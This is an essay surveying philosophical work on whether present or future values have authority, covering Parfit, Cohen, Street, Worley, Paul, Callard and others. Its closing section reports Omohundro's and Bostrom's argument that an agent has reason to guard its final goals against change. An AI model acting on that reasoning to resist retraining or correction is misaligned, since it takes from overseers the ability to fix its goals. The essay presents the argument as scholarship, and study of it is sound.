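In 1984 Parfit reused an example from *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), in which a man acts on his present values against his future ones. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

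Normally someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes may refuse when the smoker begs for one, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so if his wife is still bound, it must be because he is in some sense not the man to whom she made the promise.

Parfit's account of personal identity allows her to think this. He holds that someone remains the same person over time through a chain of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and that these links can be stronger or weaker. When the links within a life have become weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russian history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The wife loved the young man, and he is no longer there to release her, much as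 if he had died. Parfit says only that she might plausibly see it this way.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds this much less straightforward. Parfit also holds that a self can bind only itself by a promise, yet the young man is giving away an inheritance that will belong to his later self. If the older man is too different from the young man to release his wife from her promise, the young man seems to have no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has also had some twenty years to change. If she is a new self, she never made the promise. If both have changed only in part, she is still partly bound and he still has some power to release her, and Beck sees no way to weigh one against the other. He even suggests that the young man's disappearance may have made her a widow, and that a widow has no standing to revoke the document.

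Parfit could answer that the young man binds only his wife by a promise, and uses the law to keep the land from his older self. But that leaves open whether he has any right to use the law this way. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard questions the division into selves in another way, arguing that even if no deep fact makes a person identical to whoever will later occupy their body, they have practical reasons to regard that later person as the same agent. If she is right, the young Russian would find it harder to treat his older self as a stranger.

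Even if the wife should keep her promise, it obliges only her to act on the young man's ideals. On the present-aim theory, the older man can have as much reason to try to recover the land as the younger man had to put it beyond his reach. Which outcome is better depends largely on how it affects the peasants. Suppose instead that a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and at fifty he becomes convinced that the peasants should have it. Few readers would want her to stop him. Much of the sympathy for Parfit's Russian probably comes from approval of his ideals, and little from his having held them first.

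### Sobel's reply

Parfit later rejected subjectivism about reasons, the view that people's reasons depend ultimately on what they happen to favour. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagined someone who knows that a future event will cause them agony but who, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire to avoid it. If only present desires give reasons, this person has no reason to avoid the agony, which seems absurd.

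A subjectivist might reply that agony is a sensation people intensely dislike, and that dislikes give reasons. Parfit answered that likings and dislikes are not desires, because they concern only present sensations and nothing can fulfil them. Sobel thinks this shows only that they differ from some desires, such as the desire not to be in a state one dislikes, and that they could still be desires of another kind. To dislike something is to be against it, so subjectivists can say that dislikes give reasons even if they are not desires.

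The person will also want the agony to stop once it begins. Parfit said that subjectivists can't appeal to this either, because the desire lies in the future. Sobel proposes his Reasons Transfer Principle, which holds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help their later self get it. On this principle, since tomorrow's desire to be free of agony will give the person a reason tomorrow, they have a reason today to prevent the agony.

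Chappell objects that the principle would transfer reasons from any desire. A future desire to suffer agony, or to count blades of grass, would matter as much as an equally strong desire to avoid agony.

The principle might also seem to bring back the problem of past desires. Suppose a child wants to drive a fire truck at fifty, but by fifty has long since lost interest. Sobel replies that perhaps desires create reasons only when they are about the time at which they are held. The child's wish was about a distant time, so it never created a reason to pass on. But if the same person is in pain at fifty, they will want relief then, and the child has reason to help provide it. This would explain why future desires count and lost ones do not, which Parfit thought self-interest theorists would struggle to explain. It would also mean that the young Russian's wish about what happens to his land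 years later does not create a reason.

Sobel finds the principle hardest to apply when a person's later values oppose their present ones. If the principle has no exceptions, a decent person who learns that they will become vicious and want to torture people has a reason to help their later self do it. Sobel admits that such cases need more discussion. He also has no answer yet for desires that a person may or may not develop. The nurse who is thinking of emigrating does not despise the independence she would come to prize abroad, so her later values do not oppose her present ones. But she will have those later values only if she goes, and the principle does not settle whether they give her any reason to go.

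## 2000 to 2019: whether values acquired by accident deserve authority

Parfit's case for acting on present values relies on those values seeming best to the person who holds them. But the nurse who is thinking of emigrating may wonder why living near her family seems best to her. Suppose she grew up among people who put family first. If her parents had moved abroad before she was born, she would probably value independence instead. If her values depend on where her parents happened to live, it is unclear why those values should have any authority.

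Her worry can be set out as an argument:

1. People's values come from evolution, upbringing and chance.
2. Those causes could easily have given them different values.
3. If a person could easily have had different values, they have no reason to preserve or obey the ones they have.
4. So a person's present values have no authority over what that person should do.

A person can act on a value without trying to preserve it. A man who supports a football team because he grew up near its ground may cheer for it every Saturday and do nothing to make sure he still supports it at sixty. The first two premises, about how people came to be as they are, are broadly true. The third draws a conclusion from them about what people should do, and most of the debate is about whether to accept that premise.

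### Cohen's twins

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in the working-class Jewish part of Montreal and remained a convinced egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he asks how people can keep a belief once they know they hold it because of their upbringing. He imagines identical twins raised apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither has an argument that the other hasn't already learned to answer. Each then realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's beliefs if they had changed places. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions. He admits that he would be disturbed to meet a twin who had grown up in a moderate home and accepted some inequality. He adds that people without a twin should find an imaginary one just as troubling.

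Cohen's argument has three premises. First, it is irrational to believe one thing rather than its rival if you know you lack good reason to. Second, you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Third, many people can see that their grounds are no better than their rivals', and that only upbringing explains the difference in belief. It follows that many ordinary religious and political convictions are irrational. Cohen isn't sure the argument is sound, but he can't find the mistake in it.

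Under this argument, a belief isn't suspect merely because it has a cause. Someone who learned at school that the earth is round would have believed it was flat if the school had taught that, but they needn't worry, because they have overwhelming evidence that it is round. The twins' beliefs are suspect because neither twin can point to comparable evidence.

The problem also arises outside religion and politics. Cohen chose to study philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard, mainly because moving to Europe seemed more exciting. At Oxford he learned to distinguish statements that are true just because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true for some further reason. The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine denied that anyone could draw this distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments carefully and rejected them, but he noticed that most philosophers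 of his generation who had trained at Harvard accepted them. If he keeps believing in the distinction, he has to think that he was lucky to go to Oxford.

Martijn Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, replies that Cohen confuses the cause of a belief with the reason for keeping it. Upbringing may explain how a belief began, but people who have thought about it keep it because they think their arguments are better. They also sometimes change their minds, as David Hume did when he gave up the Presbyterianism of his childhood. Boot's distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the twins much, because Cohen already assumes that both have reflected on their beliefs, and each knows that her sister reflected as carefully as she did. Boot concedes that upbringing also influences how people reflect, and he concludes that it is irrational to hold such beliefs without any doubt.

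Cohen's puzzle applies only to values that involve a judgement someone else could deny. It applies to his egalitarianism but not to the nurse's love for her brothers, because a woman who grew up in another family and loves different brothers isn't disagreeing with her. The puzzle gives each of the twins a reason to be less confident in her religion, and perhaps to give up whatever she can't defend against her sister, but it gives them no reason to swap religions. Cohen suspects that people who gave up all such convictions would lead dull lives without much direction.

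### Street's evolutionary argument

Differences in upbringing can explain why people disagree, and evolution may explain why they agree as much as they do. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that the evolutionary explanation is a serious problem for realists about value.

Almost everywhere, people think it good that their children survive, feel they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and think they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have attacked their young and left few descendants. On Street's account, natural selection gave people basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than considered moral judgements. These tendencies then influenced what people judged once they could reflect. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might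 feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not blame them. If humans had evolved to be more like ants, they might value their own survival only for its use to the community.

A realist must explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. Suppose first that they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat would reach Bermuda only by luck, and our values would likewise match the truth only by luck, so most of them are probably wrong. The realist may reply that centuries of reflection have corrected our values. Street answers that people can reflect on a value only by comparing it with their other values. If all the original values came from a process unrelated to the truth, the values people use for checking are no more reliable than the ones they check.

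A realist could instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street thinks biology offers a simpler explanation. Ancestors who valued their children looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not the children really were valuable. Valuing them worked rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly say that this tendency evolved because it was correct.

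Street admits that her evolutionary story is partly speculative, but her argument doesn't depend on its details. She thinks a similar problem arises whenever scientists can explain people's values well without mentioning objective truths about value. So a good explanation based on upbringing could also be a problem for realists.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realists against Street's dilemma by considering what follows if a particular normative claim is true or false. He argues that realists can accept that evolution and value are unrelated if the claim is true, and that they are related if it is false. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma gives realists no new reason to doubt what they know about value. Even if he is right, they still have to show that their values are correct.

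### Reasons that come from valuing

Street's own view is a form of subjectivism called constructivism. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her later definition, which is roughly that something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one holds up when examined in the light of that person's other judgements about reasons. On this view, evolution and upbringing supplied the values that people start with, and their reasons depend on those values. There is no independent truth about value that those starting values could fail to match. According to Street, creatures began to value things because those that did so tended to survive, and nothing was valuable before then.

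On this view, people can still make mistakes. Someone who thinks they have a reason to treat a stranger badly because he is an outsider is wrong if that judgement wouldn't survive comparison with their other values. But a value isn't mistaken merely because evolution or one's parents caused it. A constructivist can therefore accept the first two premises of the arbitrariness argument and reject the third.

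Pain is a difficult case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation he used to find painful. He should let the leg heal because he wants to walk, but it is hard to believe that he still has a reason to get rid of a sensation he enjoys. A realist could say that the sensation no longer counts as pain, because a creature in pain must be against what it feels. But then pain is bad at least partly because of the creature's attitude. If Street is right, changing the patient's attitude changes his reasons, even though a drug caused the change.

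So constructivism doesn't favour the old values over the new. Like Nagel's formula for a reason, the definition that Guardo quotes doesn't mention a time. It bases the nurse's reasons on her judgements without specifying whether she makes them before or after she emigrates. She needs a further argument, such as Parfit's, to show that her present judgements determine her reasons.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that using evolution to discredit a moral belief assumes that there are objective moral truths. He also doubts that such arguments can discredit one belief at a time, because a more sweeping version threatens other moral beliefs too. A critic might tell the nurse that she cares about her family only because of her genes, but the critic's own concern for strangers presumably has evolutionary causes too. And if the nurse is a subjectivist, she can agree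 about her genes and go on caring about her family.

A subjectivist can still have reason to care where a value came from. Suppose a man discovers that he despises beggars because an uncle taught him to, and he also values making up his own mind. That second value gives him a reason to reconsider his contempt.

### Worley's case for letting values drift

In 2019 the writer Gordon Worley used the accidental origin of values to argue against protecting them. Some effective altruists worried that they or their friends would become less altruistic as they grew older. Worley advised them to let this happen. He argued that they cared about effective altruism because of conditions in their lives, and if those conditions changed, their values could change too. His view that value drift is generally good is less surprising given that he used the term for all value change, including changes that come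 from new evidence and further thought.

Worley argued that when someone who values altruism does something altruistic, their brain registers it as good, which makes them more likely to do it again. Other people notice the pattern and call it a value, as if it were an object the person could lose. He thought this way of speaking encourages people to cling to their present values. A critic replied that by the same reasoning nobody would have any abstract properties. The objection seems fair, since an honest person can want to keep their habit of honesty even though it is only a pattern of behaviour.

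Worley also asked effective altruists to imagine racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist even when the evidence was against them. Most people would find this troubling, and he thought they should be equally troubled when effective altruists do the same. This is a better argument, but it depends on respect for evidence and for other people's autonomy, and has little to do with whether the values were acquired by accident. It also leaves people free to protect their own values by honest means.

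The main reply to Worley was that every value has causes, including kindness and cruelty, so having causes can't distinguish the values worth keeping from the rest. If having causes counted against any value, it would count against all of them and leave people with nothing to care about, which the critic who made this reply saw no reason to want.

The same critic added that any claim about which values deserve keeping is itself a value judgement. The third premise of the arbitrariness argument is such a claim, so facts about brains and childhoods can't establish it on their own. People have to accept or reject it using values they already have. Someone who cares about suffering can admit that evolution might have made them indifferent to it, and still try to prevent it. The critic compared such a person to the winner of a race, who doesn't agonise over how easily someone else could have won.

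Another critic argued that a change in values is worrying if it comes from a cosmic ray damaging someone's brain, but not if it comes from a new moral argument, because the argument may bring the person closer to their idealised values and the damage probably won't. A third critic pointed out that people's attempts to guide their values are among the causes that shape them, so the fact that values have causes is no reason to stop trying.

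Worley answered that he was trying to explain why people resist drift, not to say what they should value. He attributed their resistance to attachment to the present and fear of impermanence. He agreed that people can judge values only by other values, but he didn't think this favoured their current values over those they might hold in other circumstances. He was also suspicious of idealised values, which he thought were even further removed from what happens in people's brains. He did say that he wouldn't consider any value worth protecting from drift, because the values people settle on in an environment are presumably adapted to it.

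This answer isn't very convincing. "Let them drift" is advice, and being adapted to one's environment is a standard for judging values, and a questionable one. A customs officer who moves to a corrupt port may fit in better by learning to enjoy taking bribes. If he is honest now and foresees this, he has reason to refuse the posting, and it makes no difference that honesty suited his last office.

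### Whether accident favours either set of values

The arbitrariness argument applies to the values a person would acquire as well as to those she has now. It can seem to favour letting values change because people usually apply it only to their present ones. Suppose the nurse decides that her wish to live near her family has no authority because a different childhood would have left her without it. If she goes abroad, she will come to prize independence because of the people she happens to work with, and a different hospital might have changed her differently. Her new values would therefore lack authority for the same reason, so the argument gives her no reason either to protect her old values or to let new ones replace them.

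A person might give more authority to values that are less accidental, but this approach has two problems. Some values do depend more on accident than others. Cohen's view about the meanings of words depended on his wanting to see Europe, whereas almost any childhood would have left him wanting to avoid broken bones. But a value can be widespread and still be bad, as bias against outsiders is. And the value a person most wants to keep after thinking it over may be one that hardly anyone else shares, such as a hermit's love of solitude.

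The case is different if the nurse's own reflection guides the change. She may come to think that living so close to her parents has kept her from making decisions for herself, and put independence first for that reason. Her reflection starts from values she acquired by accident, so it doesn't make the result any less accidental. But she now has a reason for the change, which she can examine and which might be a bad one. If the reason is good, it supports her new values, and the accidental origin of her old values adds nothing to that support.

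### Whether people can doubt their values

An argument for openness to change needs a further premise that applies to the old values and not to the new ones. In the Minds Almost Meeting conversation *Can We Change Values?*, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard raise several possibilities.

Hanson argues that people should be ready to revise their values because they acquired them carelessly, picking them up quickly from parents, films and friends without considering the alternatives. Carelessness is a better premise than accident because it makes mistakes more likely. But Hanson is assuming that people can be mistaken about their values, and Callard asks what standard they would use to judge that. She might wonder whether her love of buying dresses leaves her enough space in her bedroom. That would reveal a conflict between two things she wants, but not which one she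 should give up. If she appeals to a higher value to decide, she leaves that value unquestioned.

Hanson accepts that people have to hold some values fixed while they question others, but he thinks the same is true of beliefs, which people revise all the time. Callard isn't persuaded that the two are alike. Descartes at least tried to doubt all his beliefs until he reached one he couldn't doubt, and she knows of no similar project for values. She also thinks that doubting something means asking whether it is true. People who value something usually believe that it is valuable, but they are also drawn to it and would be upset to lose it. Only the belief can be true or false, so only the belief can be doubted. For example, Callard wants to stay up late and wishes she didn't, but there is no doubt that she wants to.

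Callard thinks people deliberately change their values by learning to appreciate something more fully, which she calls aspiration. Their other values may then fade. When she was young, she loved books as objects and collected them. At college she realised that she really cared about the ideas in them, and now she throws books away after reading them. Hanson thinks there are many other methods. People can check whether they make consistent choices in similar cases, look for consequences of their values that horrify them, or spend time with people who care about different things. Callard expects consistency checks to produce only shallow changes, because people stop when they reach something they care about more than being consistent.

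Hanson says that how much people should try to change depends on how wrong they think their values might be. Callard asks what could make someone think their values were very wrong. She answers that they may have an inkling that something matters more than they have realised. Hanson would say that if examining their values has often led to large changes in the past, they should expect more and look for methods that might bring them about.

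That is a reasonable way to predict how much someone's values will change, but it doesn't show that the changes will be improvements. People tend to approve of their past changes because they judge them by the values they ended up with, and the nurse would do the same whether she stayed or left. To count past changes as corrections, people need something besides their present approval, such as an argument they can still check. Callard's story about books provides something like this, because she already cared about the ideas while she was collecting the books.

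Hanson says he used to be more libertarian and assumed that this was compatible with caring about whether a culture could last. When he studied how cultures evolve, he noticed that the ones that had lasted weren't very libertarian. He had to decide which mattered more to him, and he became less libertarian. Like Worley, he appeals to adaptiveness, but he treats it as one of his own values and uses it to judge his libertarianism.

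A realist could argue that values people have examined carefully are more likely to be correct than those they picked up in childhood. This would favour openness to change, provided the realist can answer Street's objection that people examine their values only with other values of doubtful origin. A subjectivist who already wants their values to survive careful examination does not need the realist's assumption, because that desire is itself a present value that gives them a reason to be open to changing the others. Neither argument supports drift. If the nurse goes abroad and starts to prize independence just because her colleagues do, she will have acquired this value as carelessly as her old ones.

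## 2006 to 2018: choosing experiences that will change one's values

The nurse's route to work won't change the values she uses to choose it, but emigrating may change the values she uses to decide whether to go. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) doubted that anyone can rationally make a choice that may change their values in this way. She thought decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but that very small and very big ones need separate treatment, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space.

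### Decisions that change the person deciding

People making a very small decision, such as which sweet to take from a bowl of identical ones, have no reason to prefer one option, so they just pick. Big decisions are difficult because they change the person who makes them. *Opting*, an essay by Ullmann-Margalit from the 1980s that preceded her better-known one, gives big decisions four features. They are likely to transform a person's beliefs and desires abruptly, they are irreversible or prohibitively hard to reverse, the person knows this when choosing, and the rejected option stays in the person's mind, often as a yardstick for how well their life has gone. Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a young person talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a physicist.

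Some people's lives change without their making a big decision in this sense. Converts typically feel that they have no choice. Other people "drift", making a series of small decisions and seeing only afterwards that these have settled the course of their lives. This kind of drifting need not involve value drift, since a person can think hard about their values at each step and still not see where the steps are leading.

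The nurse might gather all the facts she can and choose whatever best serves her present desires. But if she emigrates, she will have a different set of beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls a new "rationality base", and it will be rational for her to do different things. She also can't know beforehand what the new base will be like. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem 2020) quotes the 2006 essay's description of such a choice as "a gamble on one's future self". Ullmann-Margalit concluded that the usual notion of a rational choice as the best one does not apply here, though she left open whether people could still choose reasonably.

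Parfit's present-aim theory offers a solution to this puzzle. Ullmann-Margalit describes people as reasoning from within the "prison" of their present rationality base, but on the present-aim theory, that base is the source of their reasons. If that is right, the nurse can choose rationally by her present values, even if she would later judge the choice by different ones. The puzzle remains only if her later values also have some authority over what she should do now.

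One of Ullmann-Margalit's stories makes it hard to dismiss those later values. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He then had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He had preferred not to have the preferences of a boring parent, but once he had them, he apparently approved of them. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he chose rightly and who is supposed to answer that question.

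She also suggests breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. The nurse could take a three-month contract. The advice is sensible, but each step may change the values a person uses to judge the next one. After a year abroad, the nurse may find the permanent post an easy choice because independence already matters more to her. The decision would then have felt less drastic, but she would still not know whether she was right to take the first step.

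Like Callard in her conversation with Hanson, Ullmann-Margalit thought that people cannot justify their deepest values without relying on values they already hold. Ben-Menahem replies that this treats a person's values like the axioms of geometry, from which everything else follows. She thinks people revise their values more as scientists revise theories, by noticing that those values have unacceptable consequences. Her account seems closer to how people change their minds, though it helps only with changes that come from reflection.

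### Judging each life by the person who leads it

The boring father was at least content. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, tries to advise the person who will regret the choice whether or not they marry. Once married, this person would adopt perfectionist ideals that the marriage failed to meet. If they stayed single, they would accept lower standards and wish they had married. A companion paper by Bykvist represents a case like this with numbers, where a positive number means that the person favours a life and a negative one that they are against it:

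| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| Held if married | −2 | 0 |
| Held if single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist thinks the 8 should not count as a reason to marry, because only someone who never marries would have that attitude. To judge which life is better for the person, he compares how they would feel about being married if married (−2) with how they would feel about being single if single (6). So they should stay single, even though they would then wish they had married. Bricker had used much the same rule to choose between Wyoming and New York, because the person's later preferences would depend on the choice.

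The rule also depends on how much people like their lives, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose someone would detest both married and single life if married, rating each at −20, and love both if single, rating each at 20. They would be indifferent between the two whichever life they led, but they would plainly be better off single.

McKerlie thought regret should count too, and gave the example of someone satisfied with their career who deeply regrets never having written the book that would have expressed their best ideas. Bykvist agrees that the regret matters, but he thinks the person's attitude to their life as a whole already includes it.

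His rule can favour one life even when the person would prefer the other whichever they led. If the married person's attitudes were instead 0 for married life and −2 for single life, with the others unchanged, the person would prefer being married either way. The rule would still favour staying single, because 6 is higher than 0. Bykvist accepts this, because a life someone favours is good for them and a life they feel neutral about is not. This is believable as an account of what is good for the person, but it is harder to accept as advice about what to do, because following it means acting against a preference they will have whatever happens.

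The argument also does not show that the nurse can ignore her present values. To simplify the problem, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. But the nurse has already spent thirty years wanting to live near her family, and those years belong to both of the lives she could lead. On his view, if she emigrates, she can ignore how she would have felt at fifty about life abroad had she stayed at home.

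### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

All of this assumes that people can estimate how they would feel about a life they have not led. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that for some of the most important choices, they cannot. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, in which a person has a single chance to become one. All their friends have already become vampires and love it, but say that a mere human could not understand what it is like.

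The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out two conditions for a transformative experience in Paul's sense. It teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and it changes them personally, for instance by altering their core preferences. Tasting durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, meets only the first condition. Paul thinks having a first child usually meets both. A cochlear implant might also meet both for a man who was born deaf and has built much of his life around the Deaf community. Some enhancement technologies could also be transformative, by giving people senses or abilities that nobody has yet had.

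Paul starts from how people naturally make such choices. They imagine what each future would be like for them, decide how much they would value it, and choose the best. If they can't imagine one of the futures, they can't give it a value, so they can't calculate its expected utility. This is worse than not knowing how likely an outcome is, because they don't know how good or bad it would be either. The vampires' recommendations are of limited use because they reflect vampires' preferences. The problem applies equally to saying no. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that it is no more rational to stay childless because of what one imagines parenthood would be like than to have a child for that reason.

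She allows that people could decide by looking up how parents in general feel about having children, but she finds this impersonal method unsatisfying for such a personal choice. She proposes that people instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become, and choose or decline parenthood on that basis.

The proposal does not require people to imagine experiences they cannot yet imagine, but it gives present values more authority than it may seem to, because wanting to discover one's future self is a present desire. That desire is also a weak guide by itself. People could discover who they would become by going blind or joining a violent sect, but few would think this much of a reason to do either. Someone who stays childless will also become a person they do not yet know, so the desire for discovery does not by itself favor having a child.

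### Whether ignorance is the main difficulty

Critics have argued that people can know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nomy Arpaly blames the difficulty on people's "crappy" imaginations and their habit of distrusting what others tell them. Paul answers Harman that someone with enough such experience may already have had the transformative experience. This reply protects Paul's claim, but it also means that fewer first-time parents face the problem. The critics' objection is much weaker for a new sense, such as hearing, because a person may have had no experience remotely like it.

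Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without imagining it. Suppose a tourist learns that 60 per cent of people similar to her love durian and that it makes the rest feel sick. She gives loving it a utility of 10, feeling sick −5, and a breakfast of pineapple 3. Durian then has an expected utility of 4, which is higher than pineapple's.

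Expected utility of durian = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × −5 = 4

So she should try the durian. To decide this, she needs to know how much she cares about pleasure and nausea, but not what durian tastes like.

The estimate is reliable only if those people are like her. Sarah Moss uses this point to defend Paul. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her, and other differences that nobody has measured may also matter. This is a good reason for caution, though people face a similar difficulty in much more ordinary decisions.

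Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, challenge Paul's assumption that what an experience would be like is central to deciding whether to have it. Some reasons for or against having a child don't depend on knowing how parenthood feels. A couple might have a child because they want to raise someone in their faith, or decide against it because they want to keep working in a war zone.

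These objections do much to answer the problem of ignorance, but they don't address the problem of changing values. Suppose a woman knows exactly what motherhood would be like for her. She rates that life 2 and a childless life 6, but she also knows that as a mother she would rate motherhood 9 and childlessness 4. She still needs to know which ratings to use. Paul's two conditions therefore raise separate problems, and only the second concerns the authority of present values. The man who feared becoming boring mainly had the second problem, since he predicted his new character accurately.

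### How well people foresee their own changes

Most people may be worse at this than he was. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. They asked some people to describe their personality, values or tastes ten years earlier, and others to predict what these would be in ten years. They compared, for example, the change that thirty-year-olds expected by forty with the change that forty-year-olds remembered since thirty. Young, middle-aged and older people all expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

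The result depends heavily on memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions may be more accurate than the comparison suggests. For personality, the researchers could check their result against a survey that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and the survey supported it. They had no such check for values, which matter most here.

A forecast of no change can also be a sensible guess. Someone may expect her concern for security to change by the time she is fifty without knowing whether it will grow or fade. If she has to give a single figure on a questionnaire, today's is the natural choice. The nurse can make a better forecast because she knows which way emigrants' values tend to move. The studies give her reason to suspect that she is underestimating the change, but they can't show whether she should welcome it.

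### Being glad afterwards

People often settle such choices by predicting that they will be glad of the result. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2023) discusses Elizabeth Harman's 2009 criticism of this reasoning. The reasoning seems fine when someone leaves the sofa, their book and their tea to go for a run because they will be glad they did. But Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's cases to show how it can go wrong. Deborah wants a baby and is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, without that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and prefer having them to having any other. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but that is a terrible reason for not waiting.

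Deborah could reasonably be glad later that her child exists, even if she ought to have waited. But her attachment to the child will result from the choice, and she has no attachment to either possible child when she makes it. The runner's gladness, by contrast, is probably a sign that the run did them good by standards they already accept on the sofa. Later approval can therefore be evidence that a choice serves a person's present values or is good for them in some other way, but it does not make the choice right.

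The same difficulty affects public policy. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences would judge themselves better off afterwards, once they had thought clearly and knew the facts. In 2019 Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can pass this test by changing the values people use to judge it. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging him to adopt a child when he would rather remain childless. He would probably come to love the child and be grateful, so the nudge would pass. But the government would have steered him towards a goal he didn't have, knowing that he would acquire it as a result.

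An obvious fix is to require that the person approve of the nudge both before and after it. This rules out the nudge to adopt, but it also rules out any nudge that conflicts with the person's present values. A nudge to remain childless would pass, because he would approve of it now and, with his values unchanged, later too. Whenever earlier and later values conflict, the revised test protects the values the person started with. Someone who thinks present values have no special authority would want a reason for that, and Pettigrew prefers to weigh a person's values at different times together.

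### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

In the cases so far, a person's values change as a result of one choice. Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that people often acquire new values through a long effort rather than a single decision. Her best-known example is a student who takes a music class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet appreciate. Symphonies bore her, so she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through one.

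Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate better reasons to come. The student listens today for the chocolate or a good grade, but she regards these as stand-ins for the value of the music itself. A classmate who wants only the grade will stop listening when term ends. The aspiring student would count it as a failure if a good grade was all she got from the class.

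According to Callard, this reverses the usual picture of self-creation, in which the earlier self decides what the later one should be like. The student makes the effort now, but the music lover she hopes to become sets the standard for it. If Callard is right, values the student does not yet fully hold have some authority over what she should do now.

It is less clear what gives authority to the values a person aspires to. A realist could say that music really is valuable and that the student is responding to that value before she can fully appreciate it. But a recruit who works for years to share a sect's devotion may have the same sort of inkling and make the same effort, so aspiring to a value can't be enough to give it authority. A subjectivist could say instead that the authority comes from the student's present wish to love music. Then her future values still depend on her present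 ones for their authority, and if she lost interest in the third week, the music lover she might have become would have no claim on her.

Aspiration lets the student check the new value as she acquires it, which Deborah's prediction that she will be glad does not. After a month she may hear a theme return in a different key and recognise it as the kind of thing she was hoping to find, or she may conclude that she was only trying to impress her friends. The new value has to make sense to her while she still remembers what she was looking for, and that is a reason to give it some provisional authority over what she does. It does not show that a life with music will be better for her than one without it.

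The man who became boring was not aspiring to his new values. He had seen what parenthood did to his friends and hoped it would not happen to him. If his later contentment vindicates his choice, it must be for another reason, perhaps that his life turned out to be good for him. The nurse would be aspiring only if she already suspected that independence matters more than she has acknowledged. If she takes the post for the salary and her values change through her colleagues' influence, her new values have no special authority on Callard's account.

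## 2008 to 2024: protecting values or tolerating their drift

The nurse expects her values to change if she works abroad, and she could count that change as a reason to stay at home. One argument for doing so comes from research on artificial intelligence, though it applies to anyone who has goals and can plan ahead.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. By its original standard, the agent would then be worse than useless, because it would destroy the things it used to protect. If it could foresee this, it would guard its goals against such changes. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the reasoning in a general form:

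1. An agent wants to achieve its present final goals.
2. It is more likely to work for those goals later if it still has them.
3. So it has a reason now to prevent them from changing.

A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, so the argument doesn't cover the student who gave up medicine because of the dropout figures. MacIntosh had already made much the same argument about people.

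The reason to protect one's own values can be weak. A campaigner who wants parliament to pass a bill on Friday loses nothing if she stops caring about it on Saturday. Someone who wants an oak wood to survive for three centuries depends far more on later generations caring about it than on continuing to care herself. The argument can therefore give people a reason to protect their values in others, including people not yet born.

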